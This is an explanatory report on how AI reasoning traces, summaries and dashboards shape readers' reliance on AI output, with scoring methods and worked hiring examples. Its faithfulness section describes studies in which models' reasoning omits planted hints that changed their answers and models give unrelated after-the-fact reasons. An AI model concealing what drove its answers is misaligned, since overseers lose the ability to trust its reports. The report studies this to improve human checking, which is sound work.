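# How AI-written reasoning, summaries and dashboards change readers' judgement, and how to test it

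## What AI-written reasoning, summaries and dashboards are

AI systems usually give people something to read along with an answer. A chatbot may show the steps it wrote out before answering. A search engine may condense ten web pages into a paragraph, and office software may turn a few thousand records into a score, a chart and a line of comment. Large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, now produce much of this material. People use it to decide whether to accept the AI's answer, and researchers in human-computer interaction measure whether it improves those decisions.

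### One applicant, five displays

Suppose a manager has 200 applications for one post and uses an AI system to sort them. The system recommends rejecting one applicant, a warehouse supervisor who wants to move into logistics planning. The product determines what the manager sees next to that recommendation.

She may see a reasoning trace, which is the complete step-by-step text that the model produced before its answer. Developers train reasoning models to write this text at length, and the answer builds on it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, the model uses the text to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop what fails. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models gives the length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). For the warehouse supervisor job, the trace might list the requirements, go through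 the CV, note a gap in 2023 as a concern and conclude "no". The trace leaves out anything that influenced the model but that the model did not put into words.

A reasoning summary is a shortened, rewritten version of the trace, shown to the reader in its place. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. The summary may well omit the hesitation over 2023, and the manager cannot tell if it has. The voice can also mislead, because a summariser can write in the first person, as in OpenAI's printed example ("I'm looking at a straightforward question").

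An after-the-fact explanation is a justification that a model writes for an answer that already exists. The model need not be the one that gave the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an experiment in which one model (DeepSeek R1) answered hard science and mathematics problems, a second shortened its traces, and a third, DeepSeek V3, wrote an argument for each answer, including the half that were wrong. Such an explanation leaves out the case against the answer unless someone asks for it, and it may have no connection with how the model reached the answer.

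A source summary condenses material from other people. For example, the model receives the applicant's CV, covering letter and three references, and writes one paragraph about them. Most of the original wording is lost, and readers often cannot trace the summary back to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 chatbot responses that contained a checkable claim or recommendation and that the user replied to. Of these, 31.9% appealed to research, experts, reports or another outside authority, while 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The first figure comes from matching word lists, and stored conversations do not always preserve the links that users saw, so the true gap may be smaller.

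A dashboard puts scores, charts, alerts and short texts on one screen for someone who must monitor something or make a decision. The manager's dashboard might rank all 200 applicants, colour the top 20 green and attach a sentence to each. If an AI agent (a system that carries out a task through a series of actions) has been writing to referees on her behalf, the dashboard may also list those actions. Software computes the numbers, and a language model may write the sentences. The screen rarely has room to show how the scores were calculated, how close applicant 20's score was to applicant 21's, or which applicants an earlier filter removed.

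### What the main products show in late 2026

Developers sell AI models through their own apps and through an API, which other companies use to build the models into their software. A company using an API decides what its users see, but it can choose only from what the developer provides. The table shows what each developer provides, based on the two guides already named, Google's *Gemini thinking* (June 2026 version), DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* and Anthropic's help page for the Claude app. The ChatGPT entry is based on a remark in *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use reasoning traces.

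| Product | Form of the reasoning | What appears unless someone changes the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, newer models, API (Anthropic) | Summary, never the raw trace | Nothing |
| Claude app (Anthropic) | Summary | An expandable "Thinking" section above the response |
| OpenAI models, API (OpenAI) | Summary, on models that support it | Nothing |
| ChatGPT (Fernandes and colleagues) | Summary | Typically a drop-down that the user may open |
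| Gemini, API (Google) | Summary | Nothing |
| DeepSeek, API, thinking mode (DeepSeek) | Trace | The trace, in a separate field beside the answer |

Developers' reasons for withholding the raw text have little to do with the reader's judgement. Anthropic says it supplies summaries to prevent misuse, and that the main benefit of leaving out even the summary is speed, since the answer starts to arrive sooner. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives the company's fullest explanation. It tells companies that run gpt-oss, a pair of models whose raw traces anyone can read, not to show those traces to end users, because the text may contain harmful content or reveal the operator's private instructions. It adds that in ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, a summariser model reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content.

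In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison reported that when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the model's reasoning. Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their models on that reasoning, and he called the policy a big step backwards for developers like himself.

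The argument for showing a model's reasoning is that it helps people check the model's work. Google recommends that developers read the summaries when a model returns something unexpected, to see where it went wrong. Anthropic at first showed Claude's raw extended thinking, arguing that this would make answers easier to understand and check. It has since reversed that decision, and on its newer models it may refuse requests that try to get the internal reasoning included in the answer.

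Experimenters who want to show people a full reasoning trace must take it from a model that exposes one, such as DeepSeek R1 or gpt-oss. Most users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini see a summary, if they see anything, so results about full traces may not apply to those products.

### Faithfulness: does the trace reflect what produced the answer?

Faithfulness is how closely a reasoning trace reflects what produced the answer. A reader cannot judge it from the trace alone, because the trace is part of the model's output and does not show the underlying computation, which uses very large arrays of numbers.

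A trace or summary can be useful even if it doesn't show what went on inside the model, because readers can check its contents. In an example published by Anthropic, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary gives three lines: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, so the answer is 21. A reader can check each line by hand, and together the lines prove the result. Similarly, if a trace puts the warehouse supervisor's planning experience at two years, the manager can check that figure against the CV.

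Most of a hiring judgement does not work like that. Suppose the manager typed "I have my doubts about this one" when she submitted the file, and this remark tipped the model towards rejection. The trace might still mention only planning experience and the gap in 2023, with every statement true and clearly written. She would then think the model's assessment was independent of her doubt, when her doubt had influenced it.

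Researchers test for this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether it changes the model's answer and whether the reasoning acknowledges it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run, on 498 multiple-choice questions from two standard collections, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. Each model answered each question without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hint altered the answer in 10,276 of them. The share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash, the least faithful model, to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most faithful. For sycophancy hints, which play on a model's tendency to agree with the user, much as the manager's remark does, the share across all models was 53.9%.

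These percentages depend on the method of counting. Young also reports that three automatic ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates spanning 12.9 percentage points, and that on sycophancy hints some of the methods agreed hardly better than chance. The gap between the best and worst models is probably too wide for the counting method to explain, but small differences between models mean little. Exam questions with planted hints are also very different from a stack of job applications. The test does establish that a fluent trace can omit what changed the answer, and that how often this happens varies a great deal from model to model.

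One of Young's side results is relevant to products that hide the trace. A keyword search found acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but in only about 28.6% of the answers that followed, so a reader who sees only the answer will usually miss the acknowledgement. The comparison did not test whether a summary would preserve it.

Explanations that models give after answering are less reliable. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted snippets of artificial reasoning into the traces of three reasoning models, across 45,000 samples. The snippets reliably changed the answers. But when asked to explain the changed answers, the models left out the most extreme insertions more than 90% of the time and gave unrelated reasons instead.

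The manager should therefore read a trace as a set of claims to check, and be slow to treat it as a record of how a decision was made. Fernandes and colleagues similarly describe traces as a part of the interface that affects readers whether or not it is accurate.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards an AI system, while reliance is acting on its output. Biswas and Lin note that human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, established this distinction long before chatbots. Trust and reliance often diverge. A manager with 200 files and one free afternoon may distrust the system but still follow its ranking, while another may trust it and still open every CV. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

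Records also have gaps. Biswas and Lin count it as acceptance when a chatbot user simply carries on after an answer, but the user may have looked the matter up elsewhere first.

Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, or that the reader had good reason to override. If the manager notices that the system read only the first page of a CV but accepts its verdict anyway, she has over-relied, even if the verdict turns out to be sound. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. It gets less attention, but it also does harm. Here, the manager may turn down a good applicant whom the system picked out.

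### From the cockpit to the chatbot

The concern began in aviation. In the 1990s, when computers did much of the work of flying an airliner, psychologists who studied flight crews used the term "automation bias" for the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of looking and checking for oneself. They described two kinds of error, the first being an error of omission, in which the crew misses a problem because no alarm goes off. In an error of commission, the crew follows a wrong instruction although other instruments contradict it. Medical researchers later found similar errors among doctors. For instance, radiologists who read mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas overlooked cancers the software had left unmarked. The manager risks an error of omission whenever she skips the files that her dashboard has not coloured green.

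Explainable AI, a field that grew quickly in the 2010s, developed methods for explaining the decisions of narrow systems, which did one task well but gave no reasons. These methods produced displays such as a heat map over the part of an image that mattered most, or a list of factors with their weights. According to Palod and colleagues, the aim was to raise trust by putting the system's decision into terms that users could understand. They cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people agree more with an AI's recommendations whether or not the AI was right.

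Language models changed the problem because they already write in the user's language. A readable explanation now takes almost no effort to produce, whether the answer is right or wrong. The practical question for each of the five displays is whether it helps readers catch the AI's errors or only makes them more likely to agree with the AI.

An invented example shows why the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the system is right about 160 of the 200 applicants and wrong about 40. When the manager sees only its recommendations, she accepts 120 of the correct recommendations and 24 of the wrong ones, so she decides correctly in 136 cases. When she also sees the reasoning, she accepts 144 of the correct recommendations and 36 of the wrong ones. Her correct decisions rise to 148 because she agrees more often with a system that is usually right, but she catches only 4 of its errors, down from 16.

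## Defining good judgement and scoring it

With the reasoning on screen, the manager in the invented example made more correct decisions but caught fewer of the AI's errors. Whether her judgement improved depends on the measure. A good judge of AI output accepts right answers, rejects wrong ones, and is about as confident as their record justifies. A display can do well on one measure of this and badly on another. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people deciding with AI advice and found little agreement on which measures to use.

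### What trust, agreement and accuracy leave out

A trust questionnaire is the cheapest measure, but used alone it can make a display look helpful when people perform no better with it. Fernandes and colleagues asked 559 people to solve ten logic problems, modelled on the US law school admission test, with help from an AI chatbot. People who saw only the AI's answers rated their trust at 3.61 out of 5 on average and solved 6.18 problems. Those who also saw full reasoning traces rated it at 3.80 and solved 5.46, and those who saw summaries of the reasoning rated it at 3.83 and solved 6.11. The trace group also used a different model and had to press a button to see the AI's answer, so the trace may not be the only cause of that group's low score.

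Agreement is the share of final answers that match the AI's. It counts accepting a wrong answer the same as accepting a right one, and it includes cases where the reader would have given the AI's answer anyway. Such cases are common. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People's own judgement matched the AI's in about two-thirds of cases, so an agreement rate of 67% could come from readers who ignored the AI.

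Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right, and 16 of the 22 experiments in the review used it. Employers care about accuracy, but it depends heavily on how good the AI is. If the manager had accepted all 200 recommendations without reading them, she would have been right 160 times, which is better than she did with either display. If an update then made the AI right about only 100 of the applicants, and she kept accepting right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before, she would make 115 correct decisions from the recommendations alone and 100 with the reasoning. The reasoning would then lower her accuracy, although it had raised it before the update.

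### The four outcomes

A reader's judgement of an AI answer has four possible outcomes. The table gives the manager's original counts, first with recommendations alone and then with the reasoning.

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (160) | Correct acceptance: 120, then 144 | Under-reliance: 40, then 16 |
| AI wrong (40) | False acceptance: 24, then 36 | Correct rejection: 16, then 4 |

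Two rates summarise the table:

correct acceptance rate = right AI answers accepted ÷ all right AI answers

false acceptance rate = wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all wrong AI answers

With recommendations alone, the manager's rates are 75% and 60%. With the reasoning, both are 90%.

Signal detection theory, a method for studying how well an observer picks out a signal from noise, turns these rates into two separate quantities. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the reader tells right answers from wrong ones. Acceptance bias, written c, is how readily she accepts answers of either kind. Berger and colleagues give the formulas for AI advice:

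d′ = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(correct acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. In the model behind the formulas, each answer gives the reader some impression of being right, and right answers tend to give a stronger one. She accepts every answer whose impression is stronger than her cut-off. The measure d′ is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, and c is the position of her cut-off. A d′ of zero means she cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A negative c means she leans towards accepting answers, and a positive c means she leans towards rejecting them.

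For the manager with recommendations alone, d′ is 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42 and c is −0.46. With the reasoning, d′ is 1.28 − 1.28 = 0 and c is −1.28. She is now much more inclined to accept recommendations and can no longer tell correct ones from incorrect ones, although her accuracy rose from 68% to 74%.

The formulas for these scores assume that impressions of right and wrong answers vary equally widely. They also fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and divide by the number of cases plus one. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses this remedy. A reader who accepts all four right answers then gets 4.5 ÷ 5, or 90%. With so few cases, the remedy changes the rate a lot, so one person's d′ from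 a short test is very rough.

A more serious problem is that you can't identify any of the four outcomes without knowing the right answer. An answer key provides it for an exam, but the manager may never learn how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

### When readers answer first

In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, people gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then revise theirs, so researchers could see what the AI changed.

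For numerical estimates, the usual measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If the manager thinks an applicant needs 10 weeks of training, the AI estimates 4, and she settles on 7, the weight is (7 − 10) ÷ (4 − 10) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The formula is undefined when her first estimate equals the AI's, and it doesn't measure how good the AI's estimate was.

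When people choose between options, researchers often use the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people change to the AI's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the switch fraction describes how people rely on AI, and that measuring appropriate reliance is harder. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) counts switches only where the person and the AI first disagreed, whereas Raees and Papangelis describe the measure as a share of decisions in general. Anyone comparing two studies therefore needs to check which decisions each used as the denominator.

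Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that take correctness into account. As Raees and Papangelis describe them, they cover only cases in which exactly one of the two, reader or AI, starts out right:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the reader switches to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the reader was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the reader keeps her own right answer ÷ all cases in which the reader was right and the AI wrong

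A perfect judge would score 100% on both. The scoring leaves out cases where the judge initially agreed with the AI, because their final answer could match the AI's without the AI having influenced it.

In the results from Berger and colleagues, the same behaviour can look cautious or careless depending on which cases are counted. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own right answer 80% of the time, so their false acceptance rate was 20% counting only disagreements. Counting all the AI's wrong answers, the rate is about 55%. This is because the AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, including roughly 10% of all cases in which people had already made the same mistake by themselves. The 55% is calculated here from the published figures and assumes that nobody abandons an answer the AI agrees with.

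Both counts are valid. The narrower one is the better test of the AI's influence, because someone who reached the same wrong answer unaided was not misled by the AI. However, a good display might have exposed a mistake that the reader and the AI shared, and Schemmer's measures do not count that success.

In a task with two options, researchers can also calculate d′ and c from the disagreements alone. The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which means that these readers were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to accept advice. Berger and colleagues did the calculation for each dataset and also concluded that people discriminated too poorly and took too little advice. For four of the ten datasets, they had to infer switching by comparing separate groups of people. The reluctance may also come partly from the procedure, since people who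 have committed to an answer may not want to drop it.

Asking readers for an answer first works better in an experiment than in some products, because someone who reads a source summary instead of ten documents has no first answer to record.

### Scoring confidence

A reader who accepts a wrong answer hesitantly may still look it up later, while one who accepts it with certainty probably won't. Fernandes and colleagues asked participants after each problem how sure they were of their own answer, from 0 to 100, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They then calculated several measures, including these:

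- Calibration gap = average confidence − share of answers that were right. A positive gap means overconfidence.
- Brier score = the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.
- Area under the confidence curve = the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

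In this report, "calibration gap" always means the gap between a person's confidence and that person's record. Elsewhere in the field, it can also mean the gap between users' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence, as in work by Steyvers and colleagues that Palod and colleagues cite.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems solved | 61.8% | 54.6% | 61.1% |
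| Calibration gap | 0.189 | 0.265 | 0.222 |
| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |
| Area under the confidence curve | 0.586 | 0.562 | 0.587 |

Participants who saw full traces were significantly more overconfident than the answer-only group. Adding each group's calibration gap to the share of problems it solved gives an average confidence of about 81% for both. Those with traces were more overconfident because they solved fewer problems and did not notice. A calibration gap alone doesn't show whether confidence is higher or performance is lower. It can also be zero when someone is too confident in her wrong answers and not confident enough in her right ones.

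The area under the curve differed little between the groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. In each group, confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. The area under the curve ignores how high the ratings are, so a person who rates every right answer 98 and every wrong one 97 gets a perfect score. It can be calculated only for people with at least one right and one wrong answer, so the researchers had to drop a participant who solved all ten problems.

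The Brier score combines level and ranking, so it is a useful single figure but a poor guide to what went wrong. A helpful reference point is 0.25, the score for answering "50" every time, and the average in all three groups was worse than that.

### When accepting a wrong answer is reasonable

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues against counting every accepted wrong answer as a failure, as we have done so far. It points to earlier experiments in which people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. That pattern suggests that people followed the AI too little, yet the experimenters traced the loss mainly to wrong answers that people had accepted, and called it over-reliance.

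Suppose the manager and the AI disagree about 100 applicants, and the AI is right about 70 of them. If nothing in the files indicates which 70, her best policy is to follow the AI every time. She then gets 70 right and accepts all 30 wrong answers, for a false acceptance rate of 100%. If she instead overrides the AI on 30 files picked at random, her false acceptance rate falls to 70%, but she gets only 58 right.

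The best policy also depends on what mistakes cost. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) makes this point about people who work with alarms and other yes-or-no systems: the costs and benefits of the possible outcomes should determine how readily they accept. If accepting a wrong answer costs W and rejecting a right one costs R, a reader should accept when

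chance that the AI is right > W ÷ (W + R)

If accepting wrong advice is as harmful as rejecting correct advice, a manager should follow the AI when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If accepting wrong advice is four times as harmful, the threshold rises to 80%, so the manager should not follow an AI that is right 70% of the time.

Guo and colleagues therefore define over-reliance differently. They take the cases in which the person and the AI disagree and ask how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would follow the AI. Someone who follows it more often than that over-relies, and someone who follows it less often under-relies. They then split the points a person loses into two parts:

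reliance loss = (best possible score − best possible score at the person's own rate of following the AI) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (best possible score at that rate − the person's actual score) ÷ Δ

Here Δ is the gain available from combining the two judgements. It equals the best possible score minus the score from always following the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate.

Suppose 20 of the manager's 100 files have a page missing. The AI is right on 5 of these and on 65 of the other 80. The best policy is to follow the AI on the 80 complete files and override it on the 20 incomplete ones, which gives 65 + 15 = 80 right decisions. A manager who always follows the AI gets 70 right, so Δ is 10. She loses those 10 decisions entirely through over-reliance, and her reliance loss is 1. A manager who follows the AI on 80 files picked at random follows it as often as she should, but gets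 62 right on average. Her reliance loss is 0 and her discrimination loss is 1.8. Telling her to be more sceptical would not help, because she needs to notice which files have a page missing.

This distinction changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school test questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

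A weakness of their method is that it requires an estimate of the best possible score. When every question is different, the main version of the calculation in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the answers in advance, so it exaggerates how much people could have gained. The researchers repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate and report that their conclusions held.

The argument is a good reason not to treat a false acceptance rate as proof of careless reading, but a weaker reason to stop counting false acceptances. A manager who wrongly rejects a good applicant harms that applicant, however reasonable her policy was, and showing her reasoning or sources is meant to help her tell when the AI is wrong. A useful report of an experiment therefore gives the false acceptance rate together with the AI's accuracy, and says whether readers could have spotted the errors from what was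 on the screen.

### A worked example: five displays and one exam

Palod and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who cannot check an answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Four problems were the same for everyone, and software drew the other four at random. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but mostly not enough to solve the problem. The AI's answer was right on four of the eight problems and wrong on the rest. Participants decided whether each AI answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, on top of a $3 fee.

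The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the reasoning, an after-the-fact explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation with arguments for and against it.

The researchers published each group's accuracy and its "recall", which is the correct acceptance rate. Because the AI was right half the time, the false acceptance rate follows from these:

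accuracy = ½ × correct acceptance rate + ½ × (1 − false acceptance rate)

so false acceptance rate = 1 + correct acceptance rate − 2 × accuracy

For the trace group, this gives 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552, or about 55%. The correct acceptance rates and "false trust" figures in the table are the researchers' own. The other three columns are calculated here from their published percentages.

| Display | Correct acceptance | False acceptance | d′ | c | "False trust" |
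|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 0.19 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning summary | 64.6% | 52.2% | 0.32 | −0.21 | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 75.0% | 58.4% | 0.46 | −0.44 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 0.58 | −0.42 | 41.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports the claim that traces persuade, since people who saw them had a lower c, meaning they were readier to accept answers. But they accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones, and their d′ was the highest of the five, which suggests that traces also informed them. The arguments for and against improved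 discrimination nearly as much without making readers more inclined to accept answers.

Another table in the paper gives both acceptance rates directly, with slightly different values. In that table, false acceptance was 54.2% with the answer only and 54.0% with a trace, so traces did not raise it. Readers of summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, although the researchers say this happened only with arguments for and against. Several of the percentages cannot come from 100 judgements (25 people judging four answers each), so missing responses may explain why the tables differ.

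All of these differences are uncertain because the groups were so small. The gap in d′ between the trace and answer-only groups is 0.38, with a standard error of roughly 0.27, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.90 and includes zero. This interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats one person's eight judgements as if they came from eight people. The gap between the for-and-against and answer-only groups is just as uncertain, and the difference of 0.04 between the for-and-against and trace groups is too small to interpret. The experiment therefore does not establish whether traces help people discriminate.

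The researchers' main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the answer-only group, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that traces and after-the-fact explanations increased it. They attribute the answer-only figure to participants' limited knowledge, but people in all five groups had similar backgrounds. The measure also depends on the AI's accuracy. At the trace group's acceptance rates, false trust would fall from 42% to about 7% if the AI were right 90% of the time, even though readers would be judging no better.

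Which of the two best displays is better also depends on the AI's accuracy. Readers with traces and readers with arguments for and against each judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. If their acceptance rates stayed the same with an AI that was right 90% of the time, readers with traces would judge 73% of answers correctly and readers with arguments for and against 66%. With an AI that was right 20% of the time, the figures would be 51% and 56%. In practice, people would probably adjust their acceptance rates as they learned how accurate the AI was.

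The effect of a trace on accuracy may also depend on prior knowledge. Among participants who said they could not solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer only and 58.9% with a trace. Among the few who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 80.0% with the answer only and 63.6% with a trace.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, and for 56.5% of the traces. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. However, they judged answers correctly less often when they found the trace helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%).

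## Why readers rely on AI output more than they should

Readers may accept a wrong answer because they are short of time, cannot check it, or are reassured by something unrelated to its accuracy. Designers need to know which reason applies, because remedies often fail. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention, such as an explanation, improved people's reliance on AI, five found that it worsened it, and six found no clear effect. Raees and Papangelis give complacency and automation bias as reasons for over-reliance, but these terms describe the behaviour more than they explain it.

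### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. A reader can accept the AI's answer, work out her own, or check the AI's answer using its explanation. Accepting takes almost no effort, but she risks adopting the AI's mistakes. People weigh the effort of the other two options against the benefit of being right, often without noticing. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

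The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick a maze's true exit from four possible ones. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake. The main measure was the false acceptance rate, which is how often people accepted the AI's suggestion when it was wrong.

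The first study varied the difficulty of the task. In mazes of 10 × 10 squares, the highlighted route made no difference, as the researchers had predicted, because people could solve these easily without it. In 50 × 50 mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The researchers had expected the same result in 25 × 25 mazes but did not find it, so the theory correctly predicted the direction of the effect but not the level of difficulty at which an explanation starts to help.

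The second study tested an explanation that was harder to use. A new group read the same route as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the route as a line, in both medium and hard mazes. Both groups had the same information, so the extra effort probably caused the difference. However, the researchers recruited the second group later and compared it with people from the first study, which is weaker than assigning everyone at random.

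In a small exploratory study, the line showing the AI's suggestion turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors hard to miss. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Real products can rarely mark errors this way, because the software would have to locate its own errors.

In the fourth study, 114 people each solved some hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. If an AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking its answers perfectly earns an average of 0.2 cents more per maze at the lower bonus and 10 cents more at the higher one. At the studies' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, people earn 0.2 cents in less than a second and 10 cents in half a minute.

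In the last study, 76 people chose whether to earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion or fewer credits for solving it with the route as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. A hundred credits were worth at most 10 cents, so the sums involved were very small.

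Together, the studies directly test whether people rely on AI more when checking it takes more effort, but the setting is artificial. Mazes have one right answer, and the explanations always showed exactly where the AI went wrong. The effects in the paper's tables are estimates from a statistical model, not percentage points, so a designer can't use them to predict how many errors a display would prevent.

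*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) gave people reasoning questions that have a tempting wrong answer and let them consult a real chatbot, which hidden instructions had made right on some questions and wrong on others. In one experiment with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without rewards or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% versus 87.6%). These rates give a d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones regardless of how sceptical they are overall, of about 1.2 with rewards and feedback and 0.3 without.

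The experiment does not show that money caused this, because the people offered money also received feedback, which taught them that the chatbot made mistakes. Even with both the money and the feedback, they accepted more than half of its wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for accuracy.

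If readers rely too much on AI output mainly because checking it takes time and effort, a designer should see them accept more errors when documents are long or a deadline is close, and fewer when a link leads straight to the relevant line.

### When skipping a check is sensible

The cost account implies that a careful person will sometimes accept an answer unchecked. For a reader who would otherwise accept, the value of a check is:

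expected saving = AI's error rate × share of errors the check catches × cost of a mistake

The check is worthwhile if the saving is greater than the value of the time it takes. This assumes checking never leads the reader to reject a right answer.

Suppose the manager's time costs $1 a minute. The AI is wrong about 20% of applicants, and a wrong screening decision costs the company $40. Reading a whole file takes 10 minutes and catches three-quarters of the AI's errors.

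| Situation | Expected saving | Cost of checking | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file, 10 minutes | 0.20 × 0.75 × $40 = $6 | $10 | Skip |
| Links to the relevant lines cut the time to 3 minutes | 0.20 × 0.75 × $40 = $6 | $3 | Check |
| A persuasive summary takes 3 minutes but exposes only a quarter of errors | 0.20 × 0.25 × $40 = $2 | $3 | Skip |
| Whole file, but a mistake costs $400 | 0.20 × 0.75 × $400 = $60 | $10 | Check |
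| Same, but the AI is wrong only 2% of the time | 0.02 × 0.75 × $400 = $6 | $10 | Skip |

The links and the summary take the same time to read, but only the links make checking worthwhile. The last row shows why people can stop checking when the AI improves, even if mistakes are serious.

An average error rate can obscure which cases are worth checking. In the earlier example, where some files were missing a page, the AI was wrong about 15 of the 20 incomplete files and 15 of the 80 complete ones. If a mistake costs $40 and the manager uses the same check as before, the expected saving from checking is $22.50 for an incomplete file and about $5.60 for a complete one, so the manager should read only the incomplete files.

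*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the term "strategy-graded reliance" for judging people's reliance on AI by what they could have expected, not by how the case turned out. Like Guo and colleagues, Fok and Weld hold that accepting a wrong answer can be reasonable.

The calculation also depends on whose losses and benefits are counted. The $40 is the company's loss, but the applicant may lose a job worth far more. The manager spends her own time on a check, though most of the benefit may go to someone else.

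### Whether the reader can verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. A path through a maze is easy to verify because it is hard to find but quick to follow. A list of the factors that influenced the AI usually doesn't let people verify its answer. In one of their examples, an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, and the reader has to read the whole review to discover this.

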